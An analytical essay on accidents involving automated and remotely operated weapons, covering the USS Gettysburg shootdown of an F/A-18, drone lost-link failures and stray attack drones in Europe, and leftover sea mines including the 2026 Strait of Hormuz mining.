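Early on December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles that night, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two aviators had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times, which reviewed the investigation the Navy released in December 2025.

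The captain decided to fire, and nothing in the published findings suggests that Aegis launched the missiles by itself. This was therefore a wrongful engagement by people using a highly automated weapon. The investigators concluded that the decision was wrong given all the information available to the captain, though earlier decisions, some of them by other people, had limited the captain's options.

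Much of that information was unreliable. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the investigation at length, describes several intermittent faults in the ship's IFF. Some displays kept showing old replies. Others left out replies in Mode 5, a secure military form of IFF, and sometimes a reply did not attach to the right radar track. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing for weeks. It failed again for about three hours that evening but came back more than two hours before the shooting.

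The radar picture was also worse than usual. The Gettysburg had reduced its SPY-1 coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the engagements. An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft that might have filled the gap, was having radar problems.

The crew on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty. According to The Washington Times (2025), they had just started their shift, and the returning F/A-18s appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. Some of the crew also thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

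They did not know about the fault, so they could not tell that a missing IFF reply had become weak evidence of an enemy. Suppose that a ship meets 900 friendly aircraft and 100 enemy missiles, and that 2% of the friendly aircraft fail to reply (hypothetical figures). If the ship's IFF works, 18 friendly aircraft and all 100 missiles appear silent, so a silent contact is hostile about 85% of the time. If the ship's IFF cannot receive any replies, all 1,000 contacts appear silent and only 10% are hostile. A crew that wrongly believes its IFF is working will be confident that a silent contact is a missile when it is probably a friendly aircraft. An intermittent fault is particularly misleading because the equipment may have worked perfectly an hour earlier.

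This resembles automation bias, but the crew trusted a broken instrument more than they trusted a recommendation to fire. They could have caught the mistake from other evidence. Investigators found "multiple data points" showing that the jets were friendly, and the captain could have learned about the equipment faults and allowed for them.

The ship's recent history helps explain why nobody put the evidence together. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shooting with the strike group whose air defence it was supposed to coordinate. It had returned to the Red Sea about three days earlier and took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The commanders then reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships against drones, which surprised the captain. A member of the strike group's staff told investigators that the ships had needed a joint exercise longer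 than two days to find out what did not work and try something else.

Efforts to stop the attack also went badly. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ reports that the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The cruiser had launched both missiles within about a minute. An order would have had to come within seconds to prevent the second launch, but a slower one could still have protected the third jet if the crew had gone on to fire at it.

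U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning subordinates did not speak up firmly enough. This short summary leaves out the equipment faults, which deserve more attention because they were not confined to one ship. A Navy officer told reporters the IFF problem had been found "across the board", and another said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis, including problems other than the IFF fault. Officers said the fighting, which involved more than 30 warships, had exposed several problems in Aegis software.

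The same instrument fault can mislead many crews at once, which weakens Scharre's argument that people, unlike copies of a weapon, tend to make different mistakes.

Blaming only the captain would leave out most of what went wrong. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that "I failed to effectively assess the total risk" that had built up in the strike group. The captain still had the final decision, and a cautious officer with poor information might have held fire. But that officer would have had to weigh the risk of shooting down a friendly jet against the risk of letting a missile hit a ship with hundreds of people on board.

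### People misidentify targets without automation

Human control does not guarantee that a weapon is safe. In the Vincennes and Gettysburg cases, people chose the wrong target. People have made the same mistake with much simpler weapons. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots looked at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters from close range over northern Iraq and then shot them down, killing 26 people.

Automation might have prevented some of these errors. A simple program that compared successive altitudes, with no authority to fire, could have shown the Vincennes crew that the aircraft was climbing. The objection therefore supports giving people better tools more than it supports removing the people.

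Less is known about two recent losses in the war between the United States and Iran than about the Gettysburg incident, though the losses may seem relevant here.

On March 2, 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. The first official statement came from CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the cause was under investigation. Many people took "air defenses" to mean a ground-based system such as Patriot, which Kuwait operates. But the Wall Street Journal soon reported, citing people familiar with the initial accounts, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three.

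Video supports the newspaper's version. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes apparently genuine footage of a fighter attacking an F-15E within visual range, probably with a heat-seeking missile. A former F/A-18 pilot told the site that a ground controller might have misdirected the Kuwaiti pilot, but found even this hard to believe. No published finding explains the mistake. The Congressional Research Service's later tally, *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), lists the aircraft only as destroyed by friendly fire.

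It would therefore be wrong to count the F-15Es as losses to an automated air defence. If the reports about the fighter are right, one pilot's mistaken belief may have caused all three losses, which suggests that a person can repeat an error just as a machine can.

Even less is clear about an American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026. Its pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, CENTCOM attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", a preliminary finding according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that the military did not make clear whether any weapon had struck the jet. These accounts also do not establish what part, if any, automation played.

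The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reports that an American official told CNN that near misses between friendly forces had been common in the strait. Aircraft defending merchant ships have to fly close to the drones and missiles they are trying to destroy, which makes it hard to tell them apart. This resembles the problem on the Gettysburg and may partly explain this loss, though nobody has shown that it was the cause.

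These cases cannot show whether people or machines make more mistakes, because accident reports do not include how often each correctly held fire under similar conditions. A near miss also does not always mean that someone corrected the error. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone. According to Business Insider, the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar malfunctioned, so the drone's survival was not due to a supervisor.

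### How much protection a supervisor adds

Scharre sees the human operator as a fail-safe who can notice when events have gone beyond what the programmers expected and halt the weapon before it repeats its error. UNIDIR, in its 2016 paper on accidents, doubts that combining people and machines in this way is enough to make autonomous weapons safe. They differ partly in emphasis, since Scharre also uses the Patriot losses to warn against trusting a machine too much.

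Supervisors who fail to prevent a wrongful engagement can still stop more from following. They prevented neither of the Patriot shootdowns, but after the second, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it approved the shot. Patriot launched no more missiles in that campaign. Nobody can stop further accidents this way with a minefield whose position is unknown.

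But asking the Air Force for permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively removed Patriot from the fight. By luck, no more missiles came. If they had, many people on the ground could have died because of the restriction.

UNIDIR's doubt is more persuasive for the first error, particularly when time is short and the supervisor sees only what the weapon's sensors supply. The hypothetical weapon discussed earlier makes 9.5 correct attacks and 9.9 wrong ones among 1,000 contacts. If a nervous supervisor with no better information vetoed half of these attacks at random, about 4.8 correct attacks and 5 wrong ones would remain. There would be fewer accidents but half as much defence, and 51% of the attacks would still be wrong.

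Now suppose the supervisor has a separate source of information and vetoes 80% of the wrong attacks but only 10% of the correct ones. About 8.6 correct attacks and 2 wrong ones remain, so the share of wrong attacks falls to 19%. The supervisor helps by knowing something the weapon does not use, such as a flight plan or a pilot's voice on the radio, and would add much less with only a second screen fed by the same radar.

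The number of people in the control room is a poor measure of human control. The Gettysburg had a full team on watch, yet the investigators found that the team could not help the captain regain situational awareness. A working link to the carrier, a clear warning that the IFF was unreliable and a few more weeks of practice together would probably have helped more than another person at a console. So would a crew member who felt free to say that the contact might be friendly.

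In some attacks, even a well-informed crew should mostly leave the system alone. Hawley supports near-autonomous operation when many ballistic missiles arrive together, because people who try to check every engagement will be overwhelmed. Trusting the system too little can then endanger the people being defended as much as trusting it too much. The main human judgement therefore has to come earlier, when an Aegis captain approves the doctrine or a Patriot commander decides whether to switch on the automatic mode. A commander who makes that decision carefully still loses much of the benefit by leaving the mode on after the attack, when friendly aircraft are returning.

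## Drones that lose contact with their operators

A Reaper's crew may be on another continent and can change what the aircraft does only through a radio connection. Crews often lose that connection, usually briefly, and until they regain it the drone follows instructions that someone chose earlier, perhaps before take-off. By contrast, an Aegis captain who has left automatic firing on for too long can still switch it off, because the crew is on board.

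### The chain between a crew and its drone

A drone far from its operators needs a radio or satellite link, a way to find its position (usually satellite navigation such as GPS), a working computer, and power. The link consists of an uplink, which carries the crew's commands to the aircraft, and a downlink, which lets the crew see what the aircraft is doing, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*, a report on a Reaper that crashed in May 2017.

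| What fails | What the crew loses | What the aircraft can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Uplink | Any way to command the aircraft | Follow its stored instructions |
| Downlink | Sight of the aircraft's position and behaviour | Respond to commands, which the crew must send blind |
| Satellite navigation | A trustworthy position | Hold height and heading, and estimate its position with a growing error |
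| Onboard computer | Assurance that commands or stored instructions will work | Depends on the fault |
| Engine | The ability to keep the aircraft up | Glide under control while the batteries last |

A drone can go down while its crew still controls it. In December 2024, a Reaper's propeller came off on the way to a mission. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off*, the crew worked through checklists during the 16-minute descent, then brought the aircraft down in the sea. The link failed only shortly before impact, and nobody was hurt.

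When satellite navigation fails, a drone may keep flying normally but go to the wrong place. If it then estimates its position from its compass and airspeed, which do not measure wind, a crosswind of 20 kilometres per hour will push it 5 kilometres off course after 15 minutes and 40 kilometres after two hours. A false position can be worse than none, because the computer may register no fault and carry on as normal. If the drone has a camera and a working downlink, the crew might notice the error in the video.

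### What a drone does when the link fails

Designers can have a drone continue, circle, return, land or end its flight, and they often combine these responses.

Continuing along the planned route makes sense for the first few seconds of any interruption. It can be safe for much longer if the drone is only taking photographs over empty country, but it is dangerous if the route leads towards a border, a busy airport or a target.

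Circling gives the crew time to restore the connection. But if a mountain or interference blocks the signal there, the drone may circle until its fuel runs out. Flight procedures for the Shadow, a small American surveillance drone, therefore include a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point", according to a US Air Force document that the digital-rights group EFF published. Planners can choose this point in advance so that a crash there is unlikely to hurt anyone.

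Returning to base is usually the best choice for a reusable aircraft with enough fuel, a clear route and working navigation. The base must also be at the location stored in the drone's instructions. If a drone takes off from a ship that then sails at 20 knots for three hours, the launch point will be up to 60 nautical miles from the ship. A drone that turns back without warning may also look like an attacker to its own side's air defences, which have shot down returning crewed jets.

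Landing quickly is reasonable for a small drone helicopter that loses contact above an open field. A large aeroplane needs a runway, and its stored instructions will not account for obstacles that have appeared there since take-off, such as a parked lorry. Landing in enemy territory, even safely, hands the aircraft to the enemy.

The drone can also end its flight by cutting its engine or diving into the ground. This protects everyone farther along the route when the drone is over a firing range or open water, but it may kill people if the drone is over a town. Crashing the drone as a first response also wastes aircraft, because most interruptions are short and the drone would have been fine if it had waited for contact to return.

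One-way attack drones have fewer options when they lose contact. They usually have no landing gear and may not carry enough fuel to return, and bringing back a live warhead would endanger the launch crew. Some loitering munitions can land again, but the rest can only continue, circle for a while or crash. Many long-range models have no link to an operator at all. They fly to coordinates loaded before launch, and nobody can recall them.

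### An outdated plan

A sensible lost-link plan can become dangerous within hours, as happened with the Reaper that crashed in May 2017. A mission crew controlled the aircraft by satellite, then handed it to a crew at the airfield for landing. Each crew had its own "emergency mission", a list of points for the aircraft to fly through if it lost its uplink.

After the handover, the landing pilot tried to replace the mission crew's plan with a local one. A message on the pilot's screen indicated that the ground station was transmitting the plan, but the aircraft never received it. The pilot later edited the plan twice without sending it again. The pilot had also switched off the aircraft's satellite modem, a common shortcut that freed the mission crew for other work.

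About 20 minutes later, as the Reaper approached the runway, signals from another Reaper on the ground drowned out its downlink. The landing crew could no longer see what the aircraft was doing, so they followed the emergency procedure and cut the uplink. The aircraft should then have flown the local plan, but it climbed and flew away from the airfield on the mission crew's plan.

That plan was designed to bring the aircraft home from the mission area. The mission crew had moved the plan's starting point as the flight progressed but had not deleted the points already passed, so the plan sent the Reaper far back the way it had come. The first several points also kept the transmitters for the landing crew's downlink switched off. The mission crew could not step in by satellite because the modem was off. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed.

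The manufacturer found no malfunction in the aircraft, which had reliably carried out an obsolete plan. Crews can prevent this by updating the plan throughout the flight, but each update depends on the link whose failure the plan is meant for. A display showing which plan the aircraft held would have been more useful than a brief message about what the ground station was sending.

### Three drones that flew away

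In three older cases, the aircraft apparently failed to carry out any lost-link plan.

On August 2, 2010, the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reports that its program should have returned it to base, but it flew north-west into restricted airspace around Washington. According to Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010), it flew without guidance for more than half an hour and was about 40 miles from the capital when operators regained control. They did this by switching to another ground station. The Navy grounded all six of its Fire Scouts.

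The Navy blamed a software fault. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as its lost-link routine was about to start, and cancelled the routine. The fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours by then, but flight hours are a poor measure of how well that routine had been tested. If the link had failed once every ten hours (a hypothetical figure), the Navy would have seen about 100 lost links. Even 100 successes would, by the 3/n rule, have ruled out only failure rates above about 3%, and a fault that depends on a command arriving at one moment could easily be rarer.

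On September 13, 2009, operators lost control of an armed Reaper during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* reports that the drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, so a crewed Air Force aircraft brought it down in a remote northern area. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, documents later made public showed that the drone was heading for Tajikistan and that repeated attempts to regain control had failed. An F-15E shot it down with a missile as a last resort. The Register says the Reaper failed to follow its safety protocols, but the Air Force's statement gives no cause. Shooting it down worked because a fighter could reach it in time and the wreck fell on a mountainside.

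The third aircraft, an unarmed Army Shadow, lost contact almost as soon as a catapult launched it from Fort Huachuca, Arizona, on January 31, 2017. Searchers found nothing nearby, and the Army concluded that it had probably broken up. But on February 9 it turned up in a tree outside Denver, about 630 miles away, according to Stars and Stripes.

The Shadow's software can send it back to its launch point after a lost link, but this one did not return. Its listed range of 77 miles is only the reach of the ground station's radio, and it can fly for nine hours. Radar tracked it for about 400 miles over five hours and ten minutes. At that speed, the whole flight to Colorado would have taken a little over eight hours, so it could have got there on the fuel it carried. Scharre thought it had probably kept to its last heading, but this does not quite fit the radar track, which shows a sharp turn north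 after it crossed into New Mexico. The Army had not published a cause when the newspaper reported the case.

Lost-link accidents are hard to investigate because the crew stops receiving data just as the problem begins. In May 2009 a Predator, a smaller relative of the Reaper, lost its downlink and never returned to base. The U.S. Air Force presumed that it had crashed, but nobody had found the wreck (*Air Force officials release Predator accident report*, 2009). Another Predator crashed in September 2017 after its crew lost the satellite link and failed to restore it for "unknown reasons", according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B Accident Investigation Released*.

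### Accident rates

The US Air Force counts an accident as Class A if it destroys an aircraft, costs at least $2.5 million, or kills or permanently disables someone. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Reaper averaged 7.2 such accidents and nearly 4.6 destroyed aircraft a year from fiscal 2015 to 2021. The fleet's size has changed over time, but 4.6 losses a year would be 2% of the about 230 Reapers it had in 2025.

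Class A accidents involving all Air Force drones fell from nine in 2023 to three in 2025 as of August 5. These counts aren't adjusted for flight hours, so less flying could explain some of the fall. Militaries usually calculate accident rates per 100,000 flight hours. If 230 Reapers each flew 1,000 hours a year (again a hypothetical figure), 7.2 accidents would mean about 3.1 per 100,000 hours. By late May 2026, the Air Force had its lowest accident rate per 100,000 flight hours of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine 'Concerning' Rise in Incidents*, but that rate combines drones with crewed aircraft.

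Even a good Class A rate leaves out some alarming events. The Fire Scout's flight towards Washington damaged nothing, so it would not count.

Accidents per flight hour is a suitable measure for reusable aircraft, which spread their risk over a long life. The Reaper that crashed in May 2017 had flown 4,991 hours. A one-way drone may fly for five hours and is meant to be destroyed at the end. If an army launched 1,000 of them on five-hour flights and 10 came down in a neighbouring country, the rate would be 200 strays per 100,000 flight hours. If the route were twice as long and 10 still strayed, the rate would halve, although the neighbouring country would be no safer.

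Strays are better measured as a share of launches, which gives a rate of 1% in both cases. Even a much lower rate would produce regular strays in a large campaign. Ukraine's air force counted 232 Russian drones in one night in May 2026. At that pace, if one drone in 1,000 strayed into another country, it would happen every four or five nights. A useful record would also separate drones that landed in the wrong country from those that hit the wrong building in the intended country, but armies at war have little reason to publish either figure.

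### Attack drones that land outside the war

In 2025 and 2026, attack drones from both sides of the war in Ukraine entered countries that were not fighting. A border crossing alone does not prove that a drone's navigation failed or that the crossing was an attack, and the evidence for each explanation varies a great deal between cases.

The best-documented navigation failure happened in Finland. Four Ukrainian drones came down there in March and April 2026, soon after Ukraine had attacked Russian oil ports on the Baltic. In September, Finnish police and border guards concluded that strong interference with satellite navigation over the eastern Gulf of Finland, together with the weather, had pushed the drones off course, and that nobody had aimed them at Finland (The Straits Times, *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*). According to ABC Color's *Finlandia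 confirma que los drones caídos en primavera fueron desviados electrónicamente* (2026), investigators examined the wrecks, analysed tracking data and exchanged information with other countries, including Ukraine. All four drones fell in rural areas without hurting anyone.

Ukraine had an interest in calling the flights accidental, but the Finns also had physical evidence and their own record of the interference. Investigators can expect much less help when the drone is Russian, so navigation failures may be easier to prove for Ukrainian drones.

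On May 19, a Romanian NATO jet shot down a drone over Estonia. Estonia's explanation is plausible but less certain. *NATO confirms Romanian fighter jet shot down drone over Estonian airspace* (Pala and Bir, 2026) quotes the head of the Estonian parliament's foreign affairs committee, who said it was "most likely" a Ukrainian drone that Russian interference had diverted. Ukraine apologised. The Blaze, a conservative American outlet, reports in *Ukrainian military drone shot down over NATO country, prompting apologies* (2026) that the wreck fell several hundred metres from a house. It also lists earlier stray drones, including one that hit Estonia's Auvere power station in March and another that exploded at a Latvian oil depot in May and damaged four tanks.

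Moscow accuses Ukraine of using NATO airspace to cover its attacks, while Kyiv says Russian jamming diverts its drones, according to Știrile ProTV's *Letonia a emis o alertă după ce un obiect neidentificat a pătruns*. The Finnish findings support Kyiv's explanation for those four drones but do not settle the other cases.

A Russian drone also strayed into Romania on May 29, hitting the roof of a block of flats in Galati, near the Ukrainian border, and slightly injuring two people. Los Angeles Times' *Russian drone targeting Ukraine goes astray, crashes into apartment building* (2026) reports that it was part of that night's attack on Ukraine. A Romanian general said it was not "an attack from Russia against Romania", but the country's president blamed Russia directly. Both can be right, because an army that sends drones close to a border is responsible for the risk even if it did not choose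 the building. No one has yet proven why the drone went off course. Another drone crashed in Romania's Tulcea county on August 20, in an area that Singsit's *Drone enters Romanian airspace and crashes in Tulcea near Ukraine border* (2026) describes as uninhabited.

Other incursions are more strongly suspected of being deliberate. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in one night. The Polish government called this deliberate, while Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to strike targets in Poland. That many drones are very unlikely to have strayed for unrelated reasons, but they could all have strayed for the same one, because interference over a single area can divert every drone that passes through it.

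An Italian NATO jet shot down a drone over Lithuania on September 15, 2026, and Italy's defence minister said the drone had "most probably" come from Russia (Sytas and Laizans, 2026, *Italian NATO jet downs drone in Lithuania*). *Russian hybrid attacks ramp up across Europe* (Nerozzi, 2026) presents the case as part of a Russian campaign and notes that Lithuania found explosives on board. But the explosives are weak evidence that the drone's target was in Lithuania, because all four of the drones in Finland carried them too.

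Sometimes it is unclear even whose drone it was. Teige (2026), in *Latvia Explains the Drone Blast*, reports that Latvia's armed forces identified a drone of November 1 as probably a Russian Geran, a one-way attack type, but had not resolved another case two days later. Jauns.lv's *Atklāj jaunas detaļas par dronu, kas pagājušajā nedēļā satrauca Ludzas novada iedzīvotājus* reports that a drone that briefly crossed the border on November 27 looked Ukrainian, though the armed forces could not confirm it. The armed forces said that when deciding whether to bring down a drone, they also consider its course, the threat it poses and the risks of bringing it down.

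### Whether to attack without contact

If an attack drone loses contact on its way to a target and continues, it can still carry out its mission, but the operator can no longer cancel the attack. The operator may learn a minute later that civilians have arrived or that a ceasefire has begun.

Suppose that 40 drones lose contact with their operators and that 5% of their targets become unacceptable during the flight. If the drones continue, they will make 38 intended attacks and 2 wrongful ones on average. If they abort, the army gives up 19 intended attacks for each wrongful one it avoids, which many commanders would refuse to do. If 30% of the targets become unacceptable, perhaps because the flight is long and the targets are vehicles in a city, drones that continue will make 28 intended attacks and 12 wrongful ones on average. By aborting, the army then gives up only about 2.3 intended attacks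 for each wrongful one it avoids.

A single rule for every loss of contact is hard to defend. Continuing an attack on an isolated ammunition depot is easier to justify when contact fails ten seconds before impact than when it fails two hours before. Designers could allow the drone to finish an attack only if its last contact was recent, with a time limit that depends on how quickly the target's surroundings change.

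If drones always abort when they lose contact, an enemy who can break the link can stop all 100. This gives armies a strong reason to let drones continue, and to add onboard recognition so that they can find their targets without help. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy barred drones whose operators choose the targets from selecting new ones after losing contact. It did not prevent them from finishing an attack on a target that a person had already chosen, even though the operator could no longer call it off.

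Aborting does not remove all the danger either, because the drone still falls with its warhead. Only one of the four drones in Finland exploded when it fell, according to Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026). The authorities had to destroy the remaining explosives in controlled detonations.

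## Sea mines that stay dangerous after they are no longer wanted

The stray drones in Finland fell on land, where the authorities could find and destroy their warheads. A leftover sea mine is under water, may have moved since it was laid, and may still explode. Scott Savitz, who studies mine clearance at the RAND Corporation, says that some areas mined in the Second World War, and a few mined in the First, remain uncleared because the work takes so much time and equipment (Fortune, 2026).

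### From laying to removal

Removing a mine later depends largely on how well the crew that laid it recorded its position. A warship with good navigation can record each position to within a few metres, but a crew dropping mines from a small boat at night, expecting an air attack, may note only a rough area or nothing at all.

Even a good record of where mines were laid can become useless if the mines move. Corrosion, a storm or a ship's propeller can break a moored mine's cable, and the mine then drifts. A current of half a knot would carry it 12 nautical miles a day. After three days, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 4,000 square nautical miles if nobody knew the direction. The real distance is usually smaller because tides reverse twice a day. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, drifting mines turned up off Turkey and Romania, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each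 other.

| | Moored mine | Bottom mine | Drifting mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | Below the surface, on an anchored cable | On the seabed | At or near the surface, moving freely |
| How its position changes | Little, until the cable breaks | Little, though currents can shift it and sand can bury it | Constantly |
| Use of a good laying record | High until the cable breaks | High | Almost none after a day or two |
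| Main difficulty in removal | Mines that have broken loose | Telling mines from rocks and scrap | Knowing where to look |

A mine becomes less reliable with age, but not necessarily safe. Its battery may die while its explosive remains powerful, and a trawler can still haul it up in a net. Clearance crews can't tell from a sonar image whether an old mine works, so they have to treat it as live.

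When the war ends, nobody can switch off an ordinary mine remotely. More ships may even pass near it than during the fighting, because merchant ships that had avoided the area come back.

### How navies clear mines

Navies clear mines by hunting them one at a time or by sweeping a whole area with gear that cuts their moorings or sets them off. Hunting can open a safe path during a war, while sweeping usually happens after it ends.

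A Reuters report in Deccan Herald describes the three steps of a mine hunt. Uncrewed boats or underwater drones search with sonar, people outside the minefield examine each mine-like object, and the crew then decides how to neutralise it. One method uses a small remotely operated vehicle that carries an explosive charge, costs tens of thousands of dollars and destroys itself along with the mine.

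The search alone takes a long time. According to Mint's *The navy sends in the robots to clear Hormuz of mines*, one American drone boat scans strips 100 feet wide. A lane two nautical miles wide would need about 120 strips. Assuming a lane 30 nautical miles long and a speed of 5 knots, one boat would need 30 days of continuous scanning. Several boats could share the work, but someone would still have to inspect every suspicious object they found.

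### Self-neutralisation and its limits

Designers can reduce the danger with self-neutralisation, a mechanism meant to make a mine harmless after a set time or event. The mechanism may destroy the mine or merely disable it.

Suppose a navy lays 1,000 mines with a mechanism that should disable them after six months but fails in 2% of cases. On average, 20 mines stay live. Nobody knows which ones, so clearance crews still have to search the whole field and approach every mine as if it could explode.

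The mechanism is still worth having. If a ship later passes close enough to five of these mines to set off any live one, its chance of meeting a live mine is about 10% (1 − 0.98^5). Without the mechanism, all five would probably be live. The mechanism also makes clearance errors less harmful. If the crews miss 5% of the mines, they leave 50 behind, but on average only one is live.

To skip the search and still have a 95% chance that none of the 1,000 mines was live, the navy would need a far more reliable mechanism, with a failure rate of about 1 in 20,000. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would take nearly 60,000 trials without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the mines fail independently. If the 2% came from a small chance that a whole batch had faulty timers, the field would probably be harmless, but all 1,000 mines might be live.

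The navy also has to choose the time limit before it knows how long the war will last, so the mines may still be active after the fighting ends. A mine with a six-month timer is also still dangerous to ships if it is drifting in the second week.

### The Hague Convention of 1907

The main treaty on sea mines, Hague Convention VIII, covers "automatic contact mines". Governments negotiated it after the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. China, which had been neutral, told the conference that mines left over from the war had killed 500 to 600 of its people.

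| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | Unanchored contact mines must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Anchored ones must become harmless as soon as they break loose. |
| 2 | States may not lay contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping. |
| 3 | States at war must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping when they use anchored mines. They must do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching over the mines, they must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. |
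| 4 | Neutral states that mine their own coasts must follow the same rules and warn shipping in advance. |
| 5 | After the war, each state must do its utmost to remove its own mines. A state that laid anchored mines off an enemy's coast must tell the enemy where they are, and each side then clears its own waters. |
| 6 | States whose mines do not yet meet these standards must convert them as soon as possible. |
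| 7 | The convention applies only between its parties, and only if every state in the war is a party. |

Article 1 is the strictest of these rules. A mine that drifts at half a knot and becomes harmless within an hour can travel only half a nautical mile while it is dangerous. Article 2, by contrast, hardly restricts a navy that can name a second purpose for its minefield, and Article 3 sets no figure for the "limited time". The convention does not expressly require a state to record where it lays each mine, though a state could hardly carry out Article 5 without doing so.

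The convention has a larger gap because of newer technology. Its literal wording does not cover influence mines, which detect ships without contact. US officials say Iran laid mines in 2026, and the Jerusalem Post, citing CBS, describes one type as a moored influence mine.

The convention does not apply to that war anyway, because Article 7 requires all the belligerents to be parties. The United States is a party, but Iran signed in 1907 and never ratified, and Israel is not a party. Customary law still imposes some duties on states outside the treaty. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of the mines that killed 44 sailors in the Corfu Channel. In 1986 it found that the United States had broken customary law by mining Nicaraguan waters without warning shipping. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval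 war by legal and naval experts, adds a duty to record mine positions. It also forbids mining that blocks passage through an international strait unless ships have a safe and convenient alternative.

The law of war permits some mining, but laying mines in the main lanes of an international strait without recording their locations would be hard to defend. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was therefore too broad in May 2026 when he called putting mines in the water illegal, as quoted in CBS News' *To avoid risk of mines, Navy directs ships*.

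### The Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, about a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. Axios' *That sucker is open* (2026) cites Israeli and US officials as saying that the naval commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards ordered mines laid in the strait's main shipping lanes in the first days of the war. An Israeli airstrike killed him three weeks later. The Maritime Executive's *Iranians Commence Mining in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes small boats laying mines in ones and twos.

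#### Lost positions

On April 10, two days after a ceasefire began, the New York Times reported, citing US officials, that Iran could not open the Strait of Hormuz further because it was unable to find all of its mines or remove them (Barnes, 2026, *Iran Unable to Find Mines It Planted in Strait of Hormuz*). The officials also said Iran had not systematically tracked the mines' positions and had laid some in ways that let them drift (The Week, 2026, *Strait of Hormuz opening delayed because Iran can't find its own mines*).

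Many outlets repeated this account, but they relied on officials of a government at war with Iran, so the repetition adds little evidence. Iran's public statements fit the account but don't confirm it. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Iran Has No Idea Where It Planted Mines In Strait Of Hormuz* reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister told the British broadcaster ITV that Iran had laid mines. The Indian Express reports that Iran's foreign minister said reopening the strait would depend on "technical" limitations, which US officials took to mean the mines. *Is Iran unable to locate its mines in the Strait of Hormuz?* (Chihi, 2026) notes that the IRGC had also warned of mined areas and that semi-official Iranian media had published maps of supposedly safer routes. Iran therefore gave ships some of the warning that Article 3 calls for, though a map drawn from incomplete records could be dangerous.

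American officials also disagreed among themselves. NBC News' *U.S. has not confirmed that Iran placed mines* cites two of them and another informed person as saying that searches had not confirmed any Iranian mines in the strait.

#### April to August

The US military announced on April 11 that it had started clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz, aiming to make it "fully clear" (CENTCOM, *U.S. Forces Start Mine Clearance Mission in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Bryan Clark, a retired naval officer, told Reuters that the work could take two or three weeks. According to AFP's *Pentagon denies clearing Hormuz Strait mines will take six months* (2026), the Washington Post reported that Pentagon officials had given lawmakers an estimate of six months, which the Pentagon called false.

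Axios' *Iran deploys more mines in the Strait of Hormuz, sources say* (2026) reports that Iran laid a second round of mines in April, when it was still unclear whether anyone had found all the mines from the first. In May the US Navy sent merchant ships along a route farther from Iran that it had spent weeks clearing. It warned that the normal route could be "extremely hazardous", and officials had by then identified at least 10 mines, according to WDEF's *U.S. forces identified at least 10 mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

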